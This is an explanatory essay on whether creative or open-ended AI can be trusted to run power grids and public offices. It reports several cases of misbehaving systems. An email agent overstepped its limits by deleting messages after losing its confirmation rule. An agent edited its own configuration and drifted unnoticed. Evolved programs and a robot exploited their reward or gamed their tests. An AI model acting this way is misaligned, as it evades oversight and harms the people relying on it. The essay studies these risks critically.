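# Whether Creative or Open-Ended AI Should Be Trusted to Run Major Social Systems

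## The worry and the terms in which it is put

A creative system produces useful solutions that its makers did not foresee. A social system is an institution or infrastructure on which many people depend, such as a power grid, a benefits office, a court or a central bank. Whether creative AI should run social systems is a question for philosophers, control engineers and governments. The doubt arises because people value creative AI for its unexpected results, but value whoever runs a power grid for being predictable.

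Most of the AI under discussion is large language models, which learn from text and generate output one piece at a time, drawing each piece from a probability distribution over possible continuations. An AI agent is a system that acts through software tools to pursue a goal. Today's agents are usually built on large language models.

Two experiments with power grids illustrate the issue. Grid engineers have to decide which generating units to run in each hour of the next day, a problem they call unit commitment. In *Automated Heuristic Design for Unit Commitment Using Large Language Models*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write programs to solve this problem for ten units over 24 hours. A separate evaluator ran each program, scored it by the operating cost of its schedule, and discarded programs that ran too long or earned no valid score. The better programs went back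 into the model's prompt for the next attempt. The best schedule cost $4,884, against $5,236 for a genetic algorithm, an older search method that improves solutions by mutation and selection. This is weak evidence that the new method is better, because the test is small, it leaves out the mixed-integer solvers that grid operators commonly use, and the paper gives the number of runs as 50 in one place and 20 in another. Still, the method produces a program and a schedule, and an engineer can inspect both before any unit starts.

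*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) tests the same kind of AI as a controller of simulated power grids. Its agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could open and close lines, adjust generators and cut off load when voltages had left their permitted range, lines had overloaded or the power-flow calculation had failed. After each attempt, a simulator recomputed the state of the grid and the agent could try again. It brought 17 of 39 cases back within all limits. The success rate fell with the size of the network, from 61.5% on a grid of 14 nodes to 23.1% on one of 57. When the same model had to propose a repair in a single step, without the simulator, it succeeded in 3 of 39 cases. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and a newer one might well do better, but controlling a grid would still differ from writing scheduling programs. An evaluator can reject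 a bad program before it is used, whereas an action tried on a live grid takes effect immediately unless somebody has built in a way to test it first.

### Rivelli's argument

Rivelli (2025) states the worry most fully in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, a preprint from the University of Padua. He writes about artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people across most kinds of mental work, and assumes it will develop from large language models. The steps of his argument are as follows.

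1. Societies bind people who do safety-critical work to checklists and standard procedures, in operating theatres, air traffic control and nuclear plants, because human judgement varies with fatigue, stress, bias and the limits of memory.
2. Human judgement varies because the brain itself works by probability. It guesses at the causes of noisy signals and corrects the guesses as it goes.
3. Large language models also work by probability. They usually sample each next piece of text, and training leaves them with responses that are often hard to foresee.
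4. A system that works by probability offers no guarantee of keeping to a rule in every case, least of all in cases unlike those in its training data.
5. Whoever hands a critical process to such a system therefore brings back the variation that the procedures were there to remove.

Rivelli argues that it is imprudent to entrust critical social systems directly to AI of this kind. He calls the likely result "whimsical" governance. A whimsical controller behaves sensibly most of the time but sometimes makes an arbitrary or unfair decision that reflects a statistical bias or a chance fluctuation and that no clear rule explains. A benefits office under such a controller might pay a thousand claimants correctly and then refuse the next one on a ground that appears in no regulation. Rivelli objects both to the errors and to the absence of a rule behind the decisions, and a low error rate answers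 only the first objection.

Premise 2 rests on a theory of the brain that Rivelli introduces as a hypothesis, and the argument does not need it, because surgeons' slips are reason enough for hospitals to use checklists. Premise 1 is secure but does not support all that he concludes from it. Hospitals gave surgeons checklists but still let them operate. The equivalent for a language model would be to bind it to procedures, which is a weaker measure than barring it from the work. Rivelli can reply with premise 4, that a model may depart from the procedure, but so may a surgeon. He would then need to compare how often and how badly each departs from it, and he does not.

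He also considers the objection that nobody holds the position he is attacking. He grants that serious safety researchers do not propose to give up control. His target is a looser enthusiasm, which he finds in Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and in some marketing by AI companies. He thinks it can still sway decision-makers.

### Deterministic, predictable, reliable

Much of the difficulty comes from three words that are easy to confuse. A system is deterministic if the same input and starting state always produce the same output. It is predictable if an observer can say in advance what it will do or what will result. It is reliable if it does what people require of it in a specified share of cases under specified conditions.

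A stopped clock is deterministic and easy to predict, but it shows the correct time only twice a day.

A simple cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells in which each cell takes its next colour from a fixed rule about its own colour and those of its neighbours. A child could apply the rule, but for some of these rules nobody knows a way to find the thousandth row without working out all the rows before it, so the automaton is hard to predict even though it is deterministic.

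Nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin, but in 10,000 tosses the share of heads will fall between 49 and 51 per cent about nineteen times in twenty. Casinos and insurers can build businesses on random events because the long-run frequencies are predictable.

Rivelli moves between the three terms. He warns that language models carry a risk of "unexpected, inconsistent, or erroneous outputs", which are failures of predictability, determinism and reliability respectively. Elsewhere he writes that the deterministic nature of classical algorithms guarantees reliable control. The stopped clock is a counterexample. A fixed program that contains a mistake will repeat it every time the occasion arises, perhaps in every office that runs it. Determinism does provide repeatability, so engineers can reproduce a fault, trace it and show that a correction has worked. That is a real advantage, but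 a smaller one than he claims. He does raise the case of the automaton himself, and concedes that some fixed programs are unpredictable in this way.

The confusion matters for language models because their randomness is partly a design choice. Engineers usually build it in so that the same question does not always get the same reply. They could instead have the model choose the most likely next piece of text every time, which in principle would make it deterministic, but it would then repeat the same false answers. Engineers can therefore largely meet an objection to randomness alone. It is harder to answer the objections that nobody can foresee the model's behaviour in a new situation and that it errs too often. Rivelli's case is strongest when it rests on those two objections.

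Creative AI and open-ended AI are also different. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. Whether a system qualifies depends on the observer, since what is new to a novice may be familiar to an expert. Open-ended AI has no fixed end point, so the scheduling experiment counts as creative but not open-ended. The language model wrote programs nobody had specified, but they were measured throughout by the cost of the schedule, and the search stopped. An observer who knows the goal can at least say what sort of result to expect, which may not be possible with an open-ended system.

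The word "trusted" also needs defining. In *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Maggetti (2026) draws on organisational research to define trust as accepting vulnerability to someone or something because one expects competence and goodwill. He separates trust from whether it is warranted, since people may trust a system that does not deserve it or distrust one that does. Some officials follow an AI program's recommendation despite obvious errors, while other people abandon a good program after one small mistake. Public or staff confidence is therefore poor evidence on whether creative AI should run anything. The decision should depend on whether that confidence would be warranted for a particular system in a particular job. For public bodies, Maggetti favours "watchful trust", meaning trust with continuing oversight.

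### Advising, designing, operating

An AI system can "run" a social system in several ways. It advises when it proposes a decision but a person makes it. It designs when it writes the rule or program used to make decisions. It operates when it makes the decisions itself as they arise. The case for and against creative AI differs with each degree of authority.

Advising is the least contentious role. In California and elsewhere, utilities cut power to some lines in dangerous weather to keep them from starting wildfires, and operators then have to rearrange the rest of the network. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a language model that recommends which further lines to open. The recommendations go to human operators and through their existing analysis tools. Unpredictability does little harm here as long as the operator can judge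 each suggestion and has time to do so, since an odd suggestion only takes some of the operator's attention and a good one that nobody had thought of is useful. But that condition is easily lost, and an AI whose advice nobody has time to check is effectively operating the system.

When an AI designs a program, surprise comes before the program goes into service. Engineers can take their time testing the program against a specification, the written statement of what a system must and must not do. The answer here is yes if the check is good enough, but if the specification leaves something out, the program may go wrong at exactly that point. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports on a coding agent of that name, which Google applied to the calculation that finds workable settings for a grid's generators. By Google's own figures, the share of cases in which its model found a feasible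 solution rose from 14% to over 88%. The model that AlphaEvolve improved was a neural network, so a design by AI need not be a set of rules that an engineer can read line by line. Rivelli's remedy, which he calls mediated control, is stricter. The AI designs fixed programs and procedures, people approve them, and these then control the system.

The worry is strongest when the AI operates a system, because its unforeseen decisions take effect as soon as it makes them. The main safeguard at this degree is a set of safe operating limits, which are the only states or actions that a separate mechanism allows, whatever the AI proposes. Operating also carries a danger that can't be seen by examining a single decision. If one model runs many substations or benefits offices, one flaw can make them all fail at once, even though everyone had counted them as independent. Engineers call this a common-cause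 failure. Fixed programs shared by many sites can fail this way too.

Researchers who build AI operators for grids make cautious claims. In *Grid-Agent*, Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025) have one language-model agent plan a sequence of switching actions, a second carry it out on a sandboxed copy of the network, and a third check the result and undo it if the grid ended up worse. They present the system as an exploration and say it is not ready for production.

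Security agencies draw a similar line between advice and control. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, including CISA itself, the American infrastructure-security agency. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as dams, water works and traffic signals. The agencies let operators feed recommendations from "passive" AI into their ordinary procedure for approving changes. They urge caution with "active" AI, which influences control directly, because trouble can spread before anyone notices it. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, because the models may not be reliable enough and sometimes fabricate information. The document mentions the built-in randomness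 of language models only when defining them, not as a reason for this advice. The advice is therefore based on the models' performance, and better performance could in principle overturn it.

### The main positions

Rivelli rejects direct control by AI built on language models, at least for critical systems. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that safety research must come before any large-scale deployment of open-ended agents, because a check that an agent passes today may not cover what it produces later. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect AI to spread through safety-critical work slowly, over decades, while people and organisations keep control. Hughes and colleagues argue that AI cannot become superhuman without being open-ended. Some governments, including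 those of the United Arab Emirates and Albania, have announced plans to move parts of their operations to AI agents.

These positions are more compatible than the titles suggest. Hughes and colleagues make a claim about what the most capable AI will require, and a reader can accept it and still agree with Rivelli about who should control critical processes. Rivelli needs AI to be inventive because he wants its designs. Sheth and colleagues object to the order in which things happen, and better safety methods would satisfy them, whereas Rivelli wants no AI agents in control of critical processes at all.

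The sharper conflict is between the governments' plans and everyone who advises waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor support their forecast of slow adoption with a survey of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, in fields such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this lag largely to safety, because complex models are hard to test for every condition in which they will be used. If a government handed a benefits office to agents within a few years, that would be evidence against their forecast, but not against their claim that people can and should stay in control.

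## Where the unpredictability of creative systems comes from

A creative system can surprise its users for several unrelated reasons. The software may choose the system's words partly at random. A search may find a way of meeting its goal that nobody had in mind. The system may have changed since anyone last examined it, or it may have lost an instruction halfway through a long job. These causes need different remedies. Turning off the random choices, for example, does not fix a badly worded goal.

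### Random draws

A language model gives every candidate for the next piece of text a score. The software around it converts the scores into probabilities and draws one candidate. A setting called the temperature decides how strongly the draw favours high scores. If candidate *i* has the score *s* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Suppose a benefits office uses a model whose next word will be "approved", "refused" or "incomplete", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.5 doubles them, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. In 10,000 such decisions, the model would pick "incomplete" about 900 times at the higher temperature and about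 160 times at the lower one.

A real decision usually comes at the end of a longer text, and small chances add up along the way. If a model made 100 draws at these odds, the least likely candidate would have about an 80% chance of coming up at least once, even at the lower temperature. Many such draws are harmless because the candidates are different ways of saying the same thing. But each piece of text influences the ones after it, so an unlikely word early on can change the conclusion.

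Lowering the temperature makes a model more consistent, which helps only if its most likely answer is right. If the correct word in the example were "refused", lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would cut the share of correct decisions from 24% to 12%. Consistency is also a drawback when people want new ideas. In the scheduling experiment, a model that always wrote its most likely program would have given the evaluator fewer programs to choose from. A benefits office, by contrast, gains nothing from random variation in its decisions from one claimant to the next.

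At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the candidate with the highest score. Even so, the model often gives different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, answered the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 pieces of text. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

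Rounding can make a language model produce different texts from the same prompt. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. If a computer adds 0.1 to a one followed by twenty zeros and then subtracts the large number, it gets 0, but if it cancels the large numbers first, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions inside the model. This slightly changes the scores the model gives to possible next words. The change usually doesn't affect the text, but when two words have nearly equal scores, it can change which one scores higher, and the texts then differ from that word on.

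Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate test with a smaller model, the fix slowed the server from 26 seconds to 42. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, also trace differing outputs to the precision of the arithmetic, and propose storing a model's numbers in 16 bits but calculating with 32.

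The eighty texts did not give eighty different answers. Where they first diverged, both versions were true, since Queens is in New York City. The finding still matters for a public office, because two people with identical claims could get different decisions if the server was busier when the second one applied, and no regulation could justify that difference. This kind of unpredictability is also the easiest to remove, if the office accepts slower computing.

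### Goals met to the letter

A search program tries many candidates and keeps those that score best. Because it selects only by score, it will keep a high-scoring candidate that its designers would have forbidden if they had thought of it. The same process produces the surprises people want. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, made moves that professionals would rarely have chosen. Those moves could be judged by whether they helped win the game because the rules of Go define winning completely, but few public institutions have a goal defined that completely.

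*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) illustrates the problem with an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner. Its designers reward it for each bit of dirt it collects, and it discovers that it can puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. Researchers call this reward hacking. The program contains no error in the usual sense, and the robot scores extremely well on the reward its designers chose.

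Real cases are older than language models. Joel Lehman and many colleagues collected dozens of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs that mutate and compete inside a computer. To stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, he tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that copied faster than their parents. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria had always used the same inputs in the test environment, and mutants had evolved that stopped copying themselves whenever they received those inputs, so they passed the test but copied faster everywhere else.

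Selection kept the programs that passed the test, by whatever means, though none of them understood it or wanted to deceive anyone. An institution that tests many AI designs and keeps the ones that pass is also running a selection process, so a fixed test gradually becomes worse evidence of how those designs behave elsewhere.

The scheduling experiment could have gone wrong in this way if its evaluator had left out the rule that many power stations must stay off for some hours before they start again. Some of the cheapest schedules would probably have broken that rule. A better search would have found more of those schedules, and lowering the sampling temperature would not have helped.

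### Continuing change

Engineers who reward a scheduling program for low cost have at least tried to write down what they want. In open-ended systems the connection between wish and reward is looser. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels at which it can fail:

- The *ideal objective* is what the designers hope for, including that nobody comes to harm.
- The *explicit incentives* are what the algorithm in fact rewards.
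- The *agent incentives* are what drives the agents that the search produces, where those agents can themselves learn.

In ordinary optimisation, the explicit incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the ideal objective. For example, designers who want an accurate classifier reward accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is closer to a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something useful.

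Biological evolution is the main example. If we treat beneficial intelligence as evolution's ideal objective, its explicit incentive, to survive and reproduce, doesn't include intelligence. The agent incentives, such as hunger and sexual desire, served reproduction well enough in the environment where people evolved. Today people use birth control, and in rich countries obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does. Someone who knew only the explicit incentive could not have predicted these outcomes.

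Ecoffet and colleagues do not think such divergence is always bad. Much of what people value, including justice and intellectual life, exists because humans do more than maximise their offspring, and it may even be desirable for artificial agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them. That may be a reasonable hope for research, but it does not make an agent suited to running a benefits office, where it would have no authority to depart from the regulations even if its new goals were admirable.

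Sheth and colleagues make a stronger claim, that open-ended AI is unpredictable by its very nature. They rest it on the formal definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. An observer watches a system produce one thing after another. These products, which the definition calls artifacts, might be designs, programs or ways of behaving. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the error the observer should expect when predicting artifact number *T* after seeing the first *t*. The system is *novel* if

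$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \ell(t,T')>\ell(t,T)$$

so that, for an observer who has seen a given number of artifacts, there is always a later one that is harder to predict. It is *learnable* if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \ell(t',T)<\ell(t,T)$$

so that seeing more of the history always makes any given future artifact easier to predict. An open-ended system satisfies both conditions.

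Hughes and colleagues test the definition of open-endedness on a television that shows random static. An observer soon learns the statistics of the static and then sees nothing new, so its output is learnable but not novel. If somebody keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, the output is novel, but past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Random output alone therefore does not make a system open-ended, and neither does raising a language model's temperature.

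Sheth and colleagues derive their claim from the novelty condition, which holds *t* fixed while *T* increases. It therefore describes an observer who studied the system for a while and then stopped. The learnability condition describes an observer who keeps studying it. The two conditions together do not determine how well this second observer will predict the system. Each of the error formulas below satisfies both conditions.

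| Expected error ℓ(*t*, *T*) | Error on the very next artifact | For an observer who keeps watching |
|---|---|---|
| *T* − *t* | 1 | prediction stays equally good |
| *T*² − *t*² | 2*t* + 1 | prediction gets steadily worse |
| (*T* − *t*) / (*t* + 1) | 1 / (*t* + 1) | prediction gets steadily better |

An open-ended system must be hard to predict far in advance, but it can become easier to predict from one day to the next. The claim that this unpredictability is built in holds for anyone who makes one forecast and never revises it.

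Regulators are often in the position of the observer who stopped, because they test a system in January and still rely on the result in December. Sheth and colleagues give each artifact an estimated risk and set a threshold. One artifact can fall below the threshold today and a later one can rise above it. This is a sound argument against one-off certificates for systems that keep changing, but it does not show that the later artifact will be dangerous. Harm is a separate quantity in their formulas, and they acknowledge that a failure of alignment, or a departure from human values, does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. A system could compose new kinds of tunes forever without hurting anyone, because the damage that surprises can do depends on what the system controls.

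Watching a system is also a limited remedy. An observer learns about a new behaviour only by seeing it. This is fine in a laboratory, but if the system already runs a benefits office, the behaviour has affected someone by the time it is first seen. Observers also have limited capacity. Hughes and colleagues imagine a person reading ever harder Wikipedia articles until their memory is full. Each new article then pushes out an old one, and someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will not follow the article on the chain rule. The system is no longer learnable for this reader, although it has not changed. An official supervising a fast-changing agent could reach the same point.

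Existing systems do not produce novelty indefinitely either. AdA, an agent trained on games in a simulated world with 25 billion possible variants, kept acquiring surprising abilities for about a month before its novelty began to level off. Sheth and colleagues agree that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely used, and place most current agents between static and open-ended.

#### Disputes over the definition

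Novelty and learnability do not show that a system is getting better at anything. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, make this objection and propose a different test. They study simple problems called bandits, after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. Their measure, the bit-equivalent, is the least information about the environment that an agent's choice must carry to earn a given expected reward:

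$$B_\rho=\inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} I(\theta;A)$$

Here *ρ* is the expected reward, *θ* is the unknown facts about the environment, *A* is the action, and *I* measures how much the choice of action depends on those facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep this quantity growing in proportion to time, so the agent always needs to know more to earn more reward.

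A fixed list of actions limits the bit-equivalent, because picking one action out of eight, for example, takes at most three bits of information. An agent in a public institution that can only pay a claim, refuse it or refer it to a person could therefore never learn open-endedly in this sense. In Zhu and Van Roy's open-ended example, an agent faces an endless row of switches, most of which cost money when switched on. It can set any finite number of them, and there are always more profitable ones to discover. A short list of permitted actions therefore limits what a system can become, but the proof covers only problems in which one choice does not alter the next. On a power grid, choices do affect later ones, and long sequences of a few simple switching actions can still produce states that nobody expected.

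Any such definition is difficult to apply in practice. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a simulated ecology, points out that most definitions require researchers to choose in advance what to measure, while open-ended systems produce novelty in ways nobody listed. A supervisor who tracks payment amounts and waiting times could see nothing unusual while an agent gradually changed its grounds for refusing claims. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, add that researchers have no agreed measure of either property, so a procurement officer could not currently demand proof that a system is not open-ended.

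Sheth and colleagues relay a report about an agent running on OpenClaw, a program that lets language models act on a user's behalf. The agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the resulting drift only two weeks later. This second-hand report about one agent is weak evidence of how common such drift is, but it illustrates how an agent can drift without any change to its language model, because each night's job changed the text that the model would read the next day.

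### Long tasks

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. An agent on a long job reaches that limit as instructions, results and notes build up, and its software then condenses the older material. Whatever the condensed version leaves out no longer influences the agent.

Sheth and colleagues also cite an OpenClaw agent that was working through a user's email. The user had told it to ask for confirmation before acting, but when its working memory filled up, the software condensed the record and dropped that instruction. The agent began to delete messages, and the user could not stop it remotely. This failure hardly needs to be explained by the unpredictability of open-ended systems, which Sheth and colleagues use it to illustrate, because the agent invented nothing and only continued an ordinary task after losing the rule that limited it. A designer could prevent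 a repetition by exempting such rules from condensing or by making the mail program itself require confirmation.

Agents can also become erratic over long tasks without losing any particular instruction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether language models go wrong in the same way each time or in a different way each time. They gave models the same task repeatedly, at least 30 times in most of their experiments, and divided the average error into two parts:

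$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the part of the error that recurs in every attempt, and variance is the scatter between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a stopped clock and would be close to 1 for Rivelli's whimsical benefits office.

They ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, on questions about attitudes to things like being disconnected, and (apart from Qwen3) on 500 programming tasks. When they sorted the tasks by how long the models reasoned or how many actions they took, scatter made up a larger share of the error on the longer ones. Harder questions take longer, and difficulty alone might explain this, so they also split the attempts at each question or programming task into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally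 accurate, but the errors in the longer half were markedly more scattered.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) offers a different explanation of that comparison. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can make almost any of them look plausible. The scatter would then come from the questions and would not be evidence about the models. This is a fair objection to the idea that long reasoning *causes* inconsistency, so forcing a model to be brief might not help. The correlation is still useful to somebody deciding whether to let an agent run a forty-step procedure, because it indicates what kind of errors to expect.

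Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, is easy to misread because it can rise as a model improves. A model with a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4 has an error of 10 and an error-incoherence of 40%. A better model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3 has an error of 4 but an error-incoherence of 75%. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) argues that a model that almost never errs could count as highly incoherent, while a broken one that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. Replying to the critique, members of the "Hot Mess" paper's team conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers, and one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name.

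RobertM also disputes what the paper says about larger models, and the evidence on this point is thin. On easy questions, the larger Qwen3 models' errors were less scattered. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to scatter tended to rise with model size, but the trend was noisy. In its defence, the team pointed out that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of three settings. One is a survey in which eleven people ranked animals, machines and organisations by their own impressions, and the other is a toy problem. The safer conclusion, which the team's summary now gives, is that larger models do not *reliably* make more consistent errors.

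The toy problem is also useful because it removes random draws. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. They ran each network at temperature 0 for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. The networks still ended up scattered around the target, and the scatter made up a growing share of their error as the number of steps increased. Small inaccuracies accumulated because nothing corrected them. This scatter is between starting points rather than between repeated attempts at one case, but it shows that lowering the temperature does not stop a long process from drifting away from its target.

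Variance can be reduced where a model can answer the same question more than once. When the team averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias did not change. In the example above, averaging three answers from the better model would reduce its variance from 3 to 1 and halve its total error. A benefits office could do this by having a model assess a claim several times before sending a letter. A grid operator usually cannot repeat an action such as opening a power line and average the results.

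*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) objects that the single figure for scatter combines failures that have different causes and need different fixes. The email case supports this objection. A dropped instruction and an unlucky draw both look like scatter when they happen in only some runs, but averaging is a clumsy way to deal with a dropped instruction.

*The Hot Mess of AI* tested models available in the summer of 2025 on tasks that all had a clear right answer or a clear test. When the goal itself is faulty, Hägele and colleagues expect inconsistent behavior and unintentional errors to shrink as models improve, so the remaining failures will increasingly come from models faithfully pursuing what their designers wrongly asked for. If they are right, the wording of goals in public administration will matter more as models improve, even though the models will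 be steadier. How often current agents fail in each of these ways needs to be measured in the field.

### Frozen models and changing systems

A model is frozen when its developers have stopped training it and run one fixed version. A frozen model keeps most of the unpredictability described above. The software still picks words at random unless somebody turns the temperature down, and the load on the server can still change the outcome when two options are nearly tied. Long tasks still overflow the model's memory and let small errors build up. A frozen model can also exploit a badly worded goal, either because its training rewarded such shortcuts or because it now writes candidate solutions for a search that rewards them.

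Only the endless production of new behaviour in the formal sense requires a system that keeps changing. Freezing the model does not always stop the system from changing, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its stored notes, its written instructions and the tools it can call. An office that wanted to run the same agent in December that it tested in January would have to freeze these as well as the model, or test again whenever any of them changed. The OpenClaw agent's nightly job edited a text file, so a rule that froze only the model would have allowed the edit.

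## What social systems require of those who run them

How long an office or a grid operator would have to test an AI agent depends on what the job requires. Engineers who protect physical equipment usually state the requirement as the highest rate of dangerous failure they will accept. Officials who apply the law must also let people find out beforehand how an office will treat them.

### Failure targets for infrastructure

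IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's international standard for the electronic systems that keep chemical plants, railways and machinery safe. *Overview of IEC 61508 & Functional Safety* (IEC, 2022) gives the example of a pressure vessel that may burst unless a valve opens within two seconds of the pressure reaching 2.6 bar. Engineers estimate how often the accident would happen without the valve, decide how often would be tolerable, and use the two figures to calculate how much the valve must reduce the risk. If the vessel would otherwise kill someone once in 10 years, reducing the risk by a factor of 150 would make that once in 1,500 years.

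Engineers then assign one of four safety integrity levels to the valve's task, which the standard calls a safety function. For equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, the level limits the share of those occasions on which the equipment may fail. For equipment that runs continuously, the level limits dangerous failures per hour. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* sets out both scales.

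| Level | Failures per occasion | Dangerous failures in continuous work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion hours |

A level applies to one safety function, not to the whole plant or its operator. Plant operators can make mistakes every week without breaching the standard, as long as the shutdown system works. An AI operator could have the same protection, so the targets rule one out only if the AI alone must keep mistakes from causing accidents and nobody can show that it meets the figure.

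Aviation has the best-known strict target. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, says that a failure that would normally destroy an airliner and kill several people should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators reach this figure by allowing at most one accident in 10 million hours for all systems together, assuming that about 100 different failures could each cause one, and dividing the allowance equally among them. The target is less extreme than it sounds, because it still leaves about a 10% chance that a given failure will occur at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, 1993).

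The FAA does not accept a calculated one-in-a-billion chance of failure as sufficient. It also requires that no single fault be able to bring down an aircraft, and it gives the calculation little weight if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Grid planners work to a much looser figure. In *Planning Resource Adequacy Assessment Reliability Standard* (2011), the American energy regulator FERC approved a rule for the Great Lakes and Mid-Atlantic region under which planners check every year that they will have enough generation to meet a criterion of "one day in ten years". Under a definition by the standards body NERC, reproduced in ps-wiki's *Loss-of-Load Expectation* (2025), a day counts if capacity falls short of demand at any point in it, so a two-minute shortfall counts the same as a twenty-hour one. For most of Texas, the Texas Administrative Code also limits the expected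 length of a shortfall to less than 12 hours.

*Evolving planning criteria for a sustainable power grid* (2026) argues that the ten-year criterion is no longer enough now that both supply and demand vary more. NERC also classes an area as high risk if its customers would go without more than 0.002% of the energy they need in a year, which is about ten minutes of average demand. Power Magazine reports that NERC's January 2026 assessment put 13 of 23 North American areas at elevated or high risk over the next five years.

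The ten-year criterion covers whether there are enough power stations. It excludes mistakes by dispatchers, who decide which stations run, and damage to local lines from storms and digging crews. As a rough comparison, ten years is about 88,000 hours, so an AI dispatcher that cut off customers once in 100,000 hours would nearly double the number of shortfalls that planners allow for.

### What testing can establish

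Suppose engineers run a controller for *n* hours and it never fails. If dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate λ per hour, the chance of such a clean run is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The engineers can then ask how high the rate could be before a clean run became a lucky accident, with a chance of only 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

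By the rule of three, engineers who observe no failures in *n* hours can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n* per hour. To claim fewer than one failure in 100,000 hours, they need 300,000 hours without a failure, or about 34 years. They can shorten the test to about 12 days by running 1,000 identical units, but a test run in July would not cover the winter peak in demand, however many units it used.

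Showing that a system meets the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 342,000 years. Testing many units at once does not make this practical, because the test would still take 34 years with 10,000 units.

Two papers in 1993 examined whether software engineers could get round this. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli first considered repairing each fault as it appears and predicting the repaired program's reliability from the trend. For one real program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and the rarer ones that remain take longer and longer to find. Littlewood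 and Strigini saw the same pattern in a military command system. By its 40th failure, the total testing time was about 22 times the expected time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times.

Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version failed independently once in a million runs, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for everybody. So engineers would have to measure how often versions fail together, and Butler and Finelli show that this takes as long as testing the whole system.

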